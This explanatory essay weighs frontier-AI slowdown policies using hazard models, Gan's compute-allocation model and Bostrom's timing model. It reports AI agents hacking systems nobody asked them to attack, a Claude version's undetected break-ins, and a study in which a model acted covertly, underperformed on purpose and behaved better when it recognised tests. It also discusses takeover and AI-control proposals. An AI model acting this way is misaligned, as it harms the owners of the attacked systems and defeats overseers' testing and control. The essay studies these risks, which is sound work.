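# What a slowdown in frontier AI would leave open, and whether the present pace is stable

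## What slowing AI means, and what "stable" can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies lead that work, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier AI gains capability. Calls for one date back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause. By 2026 many people inside the leading companies were making such calls too. That summer, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group.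 Critics reply that delay causes deaths, lets a rival take the lead, or keeps the world in a dangerous condition for longer. Part of this dispute arises because "slowdown" covers policies that do quite different things.

### The kinds of slowdown

Most of these policies act on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pacing rules, divides a developer's compute among three uses: inference, which is running existing models for customers; capability research, which covers training stronger models and looking for better methods; and safety research, which tries to make models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so a rule that takes compute away from capability research must also specify where it goes instead.

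| Policy | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Training and improvement of frontier models, for a limited time | Use of existing models; in some versions safety research and small experiments |
| Pacing | Progress above a permitted rate, or past a checkpoint until safeguards are ready | Training, research and use within those limits |
| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model, for a limited time | Training of the next model, and the developer's own use of the new one |
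| Compute cap | Capability research beyond a set amount or share of compute | Research under the cap, the search for better methods, service to customers |
| Permanent ban | Development above a set level, with no end date | Existing and weaker systems, unless the ban covers them too |

The simplest training pause in the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave idle whatever they could not sell. This would make frontier training impossible, but companies could still stockpile training data for later and make existing models cheaper to run. A rule this strict would also halt safety research, even though people usually want a pause to allow time for that research. Gan therefore studies a second version in which the freed research compute goes to safety. This version is harder to police, because an inspector has to distinguish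 safety research from capability research, and much real work combines the two. Pauses in practice have been narrower still. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data).

Pacing lets development continue at a limited rate or through checkpoints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). One possible limit is a lag on the models that developers use for their own research. AI systems now help to build their successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use, for this research, only models that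 finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A company could still train and sell its newest model, so the public might have it before the company's own researchers did. The lag would slow development most where self-improvement is fastest, and someone who doubts that self-improvement will amount to much can accept it without expecting to give up a lot.

Another form of pacing is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates per month, and a company that reaches the ceiling has to slow down or make its systems safer. Checkpoints are based on capability instead. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It has also proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond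 human ability, may exceed people. Such a limit applies to the level of capability rather than how fast it grows, so it doesn't slow a developer down until they get near it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count a delayed release as pacing, because capability keeps growing at the same speed inside the companies. A delay gives testers more time with each model and looks like a slowdown from outside because the public waits longer. Meanwhile, the company can use the finished model to help build the next one.

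A compute cap can be set as a fixed amount or as a share of a company's compute, and a share allows more compute for capability research as the company's total grows, while a fixed amount does not. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule that reserves at least 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, and its total compute quadruples every year. At that rate, the 5 percent share would equal the original half after about 20 months. Neither kind of cap stops people from finding methods that get more capability out of the same chips. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

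Few people who want AI development to stop say whether they mean a permanent ban, which no condition would lift, or an indefinite pause, which might end once someone shows how to proceed safely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not help much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first reason would no longer apply if an indefinite pause included every relevant party, and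 asks Amodei whether he would then support one.

### Adding up danger over time

Adding up the danger across months helps compare a fast path with a slow one. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the sum of that rate over a period. Gan gives the standard calculation. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

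The probability is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over short periods the difference between the cumulative hazard and the probability is trivial. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard is 1.2, which is too high to be a probability, and the actual probability is about 70 percent.

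We can also calculate a monthly hazard rate from a total probability. The AI Futures Project supposes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed run of 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average. The group's example of a risk ceiling is 1 percent a month for each company. If three companies are at the ceiling, the hazards add to 3 percent a month, which gives a probability of about 30 percent over a year. The group offers these inputs as illustrative judgments. Nobody has measured such a hazard rate, and people who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about the rate by a factor of ten or more before they get to policy.

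### State risk and transition risk

According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. A family in a house with faulty wiring runs some chance of fire every night, so it has a reason to get the wiring fixed soon. Similarly, a planet that cannot deflect asteroids is more likely to be hit by 2030 than by 2029.

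Transition risk, or step risk, is the risk of moving from one condition to another, as in crossing a busy road. Waiting on the pavement doesn't make the crossing more dangerous, and it makes sense if the traffic is about to thin out. So transition risk alone is not a reason to hurry or to delay, but it becomes a reason to delay if the extra time would make the transition safer.

Frontier AI carries both state risk and transition risk. State risk comes from models in use, which can act against their developers' intentions and have more chances to do so with each further month. Transition risk comes from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model, a slower pace spreads the same capability gains over more months, which adds state risk and does not by itself change transition risk. A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

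Suppose, to use invented numbers, that having frontier models in the world carries a hazard of 0.005 a month, and that reaching some higher level of capability carries a further 0.10 in total, however long it takes. If it takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, or a probability of about 17 percent. If it takes 30 months and nobody learns anything on the way, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the probability is about 22 percent. The extra year adds 0.06, so it lowers the overall risk only if the safety research done in the meantime reduces the total by more than 0.06.

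Safety knowledge gained early can protect every later model, so one good year could lower both the state risk and the transition risk. Amodei worries about speed itself because he fears that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. In Gan's terms, he is claiming that knowledge lags behind capability on the fast path, so the same step is more dangerous when developers take it sooner. As Gan says, we don't know how much protection a month of research provides. The distinction between state and transition risk also applies beyond AI, since the world faces other state risks while it waits. A growth model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner centres on this idea.

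### What "stable" can mean

People who ask whether the present pace of AI is stable may mean any of three things, and a pace can be stable in one sense but not in the others.

In the plainest sense, a stable pace is a steady one, with progress continuing next year much as it did this year. Whether progress is steady depends on the measure, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows at a constant percentage rate but by a larger amount each time. Gan cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That trend can continue only while the supply of chips, power and money grows with it. AI's own contribution to research could also speed up progress. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic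 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This sense of "stable" raises the questions of how long the inputs can keep growing and whether developers would make up the lost ground after a pause.

A pace can also be stable in the sense of a game-theory equilibrium, where no competitor gains by abandoning it. An agreed slowdown is unstable in this sense if the first party to break it takes the lead. A reckless race may be stable if anyone who slows down alone falls behind, so a stable pace isn't necessarily a good one. This kind of stability is relevant to whether one company or country can slow down by itself, and to whether rival states could keep an agreement and notice a breakout, meaning a secret or open return to the restricted work.

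In its most demanding sense, "stable" describes a condition that society can remain in without risk accumulating. A constant hazard, however small, fails this test if the condition lasts long enough. At 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years is about a quarter of one percent. The total hazard stays bounded only if the rate falls fast enough. If the rate started at 1 percent a month and halved after every year, the yearly hazards would be 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on. Their sum would never exceed 0.24, and the probability of catastrophe would never exceed about 21 percent, even over unlimited time. Whether a halt to frontier AI would be stable in this sense depends on which other catastrophic risks continue during the halt, how dangerous existing AI is, and whether the progress the halt prevents would have provided the means of lowering those risks.

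### The position in early December 2026

Leading developers now ask for limits on their own industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. On the same day, Amodei called for legislation to slow the frontier. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, after a training delay at OpenAI in September. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Häggström finds this period almost too short to discuss. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The proposed laws have not been enacted, and no government appears to have set a binding limit on the rate of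 progress.

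## The case for slowing down so that safety can catch up

### What developers would do with the time

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in it because he did not know what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception, manipulation or hacking, so researchers who feared that later systems would do these things had almost nothing to study. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei compares studying these dangers in 2023 models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, both about how to build AI well and about how it goes wrong.

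Two things convinced him that they need more time to do so. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, through recursive self-improvement. The second was the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

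He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants the time used for "operational excellence" (care in the everyday running of a laboratory), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing. The Israeli news site ynet adds in *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* that he wants tests that the models cannot cheat.

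thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a longer list from another supporter of pacing, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the summer's open letter. Thomas would use the time to give outside auditors practice at overseeing AI companies, automate alignment research, build stronger controls for models that might be misaligned, investigate individual incidents in depth and prepare society for biological attacks. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at very roughly 40 percent. With risks this high, he says, most moral theories would put reducing them ahead of AI's benefits, since a slowdown would do little more than postpone those benefits.

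Samuel Hammond, an economist whom thezvi also quotes, makes a different argument for the same policy. Because humans do research slowly, there has so far been a gap between one model and the next, and researchers have used it to probe the new model, design better tests and repair their defences. Hammond expects that once AI does all the research, an improvement that now takes three to six months could arrive every 24 hours. Pacing would deliberately restore the gaps. His argument holds even if progress speeds up far less than he expects, because safety work falls behind once the gaps are shorter than the time needed to examine a model.

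None of these people wants AI to stop advancing. Dean Ball, another signatory, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

### The case for a full stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that slowing down would not help enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and a model can score well while acquiring aims that nobody chose. While the model is weak, its developers can notice this and retrain it. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, they can't, so their methods have to work the first time, in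 conditions they have never been able to test. Slowing down would only postpone that moment, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt.

Häggström also objects that the present offers would gain little time. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, a guess he considers optimistic. Anthropic's wait of 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days. He would welcome three extra months if the only alternative were full speed, but Anthropic could also abandon the project. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever their competitors do.

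Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay automation. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff of self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei says would make the difference. The measures he has quantified would therefore have to be much stricter to match his argument.

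Lifland's position is between Amodei's and Häggström's. He agrees with Amodei that more time can make AI safer, but disagrees about how much time it takes. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

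### Whether present systems can teach enough

In his November essay, Amodei says the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and thinks developers can make the risk very small with the right choices. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that safe development was impossible.

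thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. He agrees that, for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice. But he finds no explanation of why Anthropic should be able to build much stronger systems safely, or of how Amodei would find out that it could not. The second complaint seems to me the more serious one, because a promise to stop only means something if some observation would trigger it.

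The disagreement is about which lessons still hold for a stronger model. Some probably do. According to ynet, an early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover this until August, even after a broad internal review. Better logs and closer monitoring would have caught it sooner, and a company that learns to keep them will benefit with its next model too. Other lessons may not last. Developers who see a model behave well while they can catch and correct it learn little about what it would do once they couldn't. Amodei's case requires most of the important lessons to last, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive one can't be learned in advance.

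thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that anyone has a plan for that later stage. He describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI, and by using aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Barak himself says that the present path would fail. His proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows of no good way to set one. The only plan thezvi knows of that avoids handing control to AI, and that isn't at least as bad, is not to build superintelligence.

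### A model of what research time buys

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can be used to work out what the optimistic premise implies. It is a working paper by a single economist, and its inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan models one laboratory over the group's 18-month timeline for reaching an AI that beats top experts. At full speed, the laboratory devotes 45 percent of its compute to customers, 5 percent to safety research and 50 percent to capability research.

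Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, which lowers the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Gan writes the monthly hazard as

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. State hazard and step hazard are the monthly rates of state risk and transition risk. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the total. At the usual 5 percent share of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of the share. Moving all compute to safety raises the share 20-fold but speeds up learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74 times. At that speed, the hazard halves every 2.9 months.

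A regulator in this model promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could then overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory would have to halve it about 5.8 times, which at 2.9 months each takes about 17 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the two promises look compatible. But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take longer than 30 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

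The 17-month figure is a minimum because it leaves no compute for building the stronger models. Gan's solution is for the laboratory to put all its compute into safety for a year before it resumes development. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety. Customers get nothing until month 30. The laboratory can keep both promises under this plan as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. This is higher than the 57 percent minimum partly because the final advance also carries step hazard.

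| Plan | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% share | 100% | 9%, with the monthly ceiling broken | 4.7% |
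| 7.5 months of safety research, then a 40% share | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

A plan that gives up 13 percent of services over five years reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Over two years, customers lose all services under this plan, and the five-year loss is low only because full service resumes after month 30. The plan with the smallest loss in the table gives up about half of two years' services.

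An early pause reduces the hazard more than a late one. At the start, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.6 percent of the cumulative hazard still ahead, because knowledge grows at that rate. This comes to 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119. Waiting for that month adds only 0.002, because the first model is not yet very dangerous, so the net saving is 0.117. By month 16 the saving is negative, because the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Three quarters of the hazard on the full-speed path falls in the last three months, so a laboratory that waits for clear signs of danger may pause too late to benefit.

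The 8 percent figure depends heavily on Gan's inputs. The AI Futures Project guessed that capping each company's risk would cut the probability of takeover from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that drop. Gan therefore assumes that more time improves safety, so the model cannot be evidence that it does. Gan also counts danger only until the final AI model arrives, on the assumption that an AI of that ability, still under control, could help align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares think the worst danger begins at about that point.

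The starting risk of 75 percent is also much higher than many experts' estimates. Gan cites a forecast of a 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and every hazard shrank in proportion, the plan that lowers the risk from 75 to 8 percent would lower it from 10 to about 0.6 percent. Giving up the same services would then reduce the risk by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

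Gan also varies how much early knowledge still protects later models, the point on which Amodei and the advocates of a full stop disagree. If all of it carries over, a year's pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, lowers the risk by 60 points. If only half still applies to the final model, the pause lowers it by 44. If half is lost and research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time for the pause is month 9, because earlier work is less productive and more of it goes out of date. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 follows the same logic.

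In the extreme case, where safety research has no effect, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models and learns nothing from the delay. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present research cannot protect people from a superintelligence, pacing could slightly increase the risk in this model.

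A permanent stop avoids the later steps but leaves existing models in place. With Gan's numbers, staying at the starting level carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month. If nobody learns anything, the probability reaches about 25 percent over ten years. If safety research continues at the assumed rate, the hazard shrinks fast enough that the total probability never exceeds about 2.7 percent, however long the stop lasts. So under a permanent stop, the danger stops accumulating only if safety research works or people also withdraw the most dangerous existing models.

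### How productive safety research has been

Amodei points out that today's models are better research subjects than those of 2023, which is a reason to expect faster learning. Researchers can measure whether a method changes a model's behaviour in tests, but nobody has measured how much hazard a month of research removes.

In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported one of the better results of this kind in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then tested it on tasks unlike those in its training. The share of cases in which it acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, a 32-fold reduction, or five halvings. If covert actions in tests measured the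 hazard, this one project would have achieved most of the 5.8 halvings that Gan's final model needs.

They do not measure it, and the same study gives a reason. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests, which would not protect anyone when the model is in real use. The study supports Amodei's claim that current models are worth studying, since nobody could have run this experiment on a model too weak to deceive. It also supports his critics, because a more capable model will probably be better at recognising a test.

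The incidents of 2026 suggest that methods that worked in tests had not yet made AI reliable in use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened less than a year after the o3 study. But much of what went wrong that year was a failure to monitor or contain the models, which companies already know how to do better. Extra time seems most likely to help with monitoring and containment, whether or not anyone solves the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

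Developers also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks. If other models show the same weakness, AI help will speed up capability research more than safety research, and safety will fall further behind as long as nobody limits the pace. That would strengthen the case for slowing down, but each month of delay would also improve safety less than the companies' plans assume.

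A safe path takes much longer when research is less productive. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the hazard ceiling finishes 12 months late if research is as productive as assumed, but needs 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter. Amodei's year or two is close to the first two figures, and Lifland's "many years" is closer to the last. To choose between these estimates, researchers would need to learn how much their methods reduce real danger and whether a method developed on one model still works on the next.

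## The case that delay costs the lives of people now living

Gan measures the harm of a slower path by the customer services lost. If more advanced AI could cure fatal diseases, the harm would also include the deaths of people waiting for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. He works out how long people now alive should want to wait for a superintelligence if waiting makes it safer. For this calculation he takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by how they affect particular people, here those now alive, and not by how many people come to exist later.

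### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Without surgery, a patient with advanced coronary disease might expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. A bypass carries a much larger chance of death on the operating table, but many more years of good health if it succeeds. The patient might still put it off if a better surgeon is on the way. Like a patient who never has the surgery, people now living will die even if no one builds superintelligence, nearly all of them within decades.

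The simplest version of his model has two options, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

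(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even at a risk of 90 percent, the average person could expect 140 more years.

The threshold depends on how much people would gain from success. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

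### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, since safety research may make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year until the launch, and the risk of launching shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

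(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives about 19 percent. A world that starts with a 20 percent risk should therefore wait 8 months, and one that starts with 50 percent should wait 9.4 years. Both should then launch with nearly one chance in five that everyone dies.

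The best delay is shorter when safety research progresses either fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 3.9 years when research halves the risk every year, and zero when research lowers it by 1 percent a year.

Bostrom then adds three considerations, each on top of the last. The first is that some people care less about a benefit the further off it is. With a discount of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the current one, and waiting looks better. The second consideration, quality of life, usually favors launching sooner, since people lose more by postponing a life that is twice as good. But with the same discount and 10 percent yearly progress, even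 an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting raises the chance of reaching that future.

Finally, ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their lifespan or kill them. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

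The delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds in the second column follow from its formulas.

| What the model counts | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
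| Also a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Also the diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last row, the risk at launch is 18, 21 and 48 percent respectively. Even the most cautious of these people would accept a very dangerous launch if safety research were slow.

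The shorter delays are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in the model. A constant rate can give the right average lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the early years, since most people with 40 years left will not die in the next ten. With a rate of 0.75 to 1 percent, which allows for people now alive growing older, the basic formula gives a wait of about nine to eleven years in the 20 percent case instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is 6 to 8 percent. People would still die during a delay, but far fewer would die during a short one than the model implies.

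The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch, and many of them have less time to wait for a safer one. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is shorter if policy gives extra weight to the worse off, as many moral philosophers think it should, but he doesn't calculate how much shorter.

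Bostrom considers one view that would reverse this result, which he calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, so the young have the most to lose from an early launch and their interests should come first. He rejects it because the new medicine would remove the things that make very old age unattractive today, such as illness and loneliness. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

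### Building quickly and releasing slowly

Bostrom's fuller model separates the time before anyone has artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), from a pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and then 2 percent a year.

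Suppose that AGI is five years away and that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause before launch is about 9 months, which puts the launch at 5.8 years and the risk at 9.4 percent. If people could build AGI immediately, the best pause would be 1.3 years and the risk at launch about 10.5 percent. Launch therefore comes four and a half years later in the first case, but the risk is only about one percentage point lower. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

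The length of the pause could also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and tests give imperfect evidence. Developers launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, as long as those in charge are willing to act on the results.

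Gan's model supports an early pause instead, mainly because it assumes that a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists. In Bostrom's model, the AI itself can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so developers can study a finished system for a year without risking its escape. He does consider a world in which near-AGI systems double the death rate during the pause, which cuts the best pause in the example above from 9 months to under 4. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which shows that AI can do harm before its release. The more capable a system is, the less reasonable it is to assume that keeping it in the laboratory is safe.

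### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm, even if the pause looks good in a model. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. A campaign could drive some supporters to extremism or violence. It could also lead AI companies to unite against their critics, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

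Badly designed rules might produce paperwork without reducing danger. Development could continue in secret, move to less scrupulous countries, or shift into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Calls for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between states. If states agreed to stop, some might cheat, and accusations of cheating could cause conflict.

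A pause that everyone obeyed could still cause a recession and make people more willing to fight over limited resources. Enforcing it might require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. People would also be exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI and to dangers unrelated to AI. Better chips and methods could make progress explosive once the pause ended, or the pause might never end.

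Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and he notes that a failed campaign might at least bring more money to safety research. Most of the harms could also follow from the late pause he favours. He thinks a pause is least risky when the leading developer stops by itself and uses up its lead. But he puts present leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses in his tables.

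### Objections to the model

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. In the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies therefore scores the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Readers objected that almost everyone would find the second option horrible, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, since the survivors of the second could have descendants.

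Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to continue. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are fair replies to the comparison with a lottery, but the problem remains in his later models, where launching at a 20 percent risk scores the same as the certain death of about 1.6 billion people.

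Other critics object to leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the omission especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He suspects that stating the limits of the analysis lets Bostrom recommend speed while disowning the recommendation. He also thinks the model misdescribes people now alive, because many of them care about future generations and would refuse a 1,000-year life if it meant even a 1 percent risk of extinction. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss such consent.

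Bostrom answers that the person-affecting view may be part of the truth and is worth working out by itself, though he wouldn't defend it as the whole truth. He adds that voters and governments already give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

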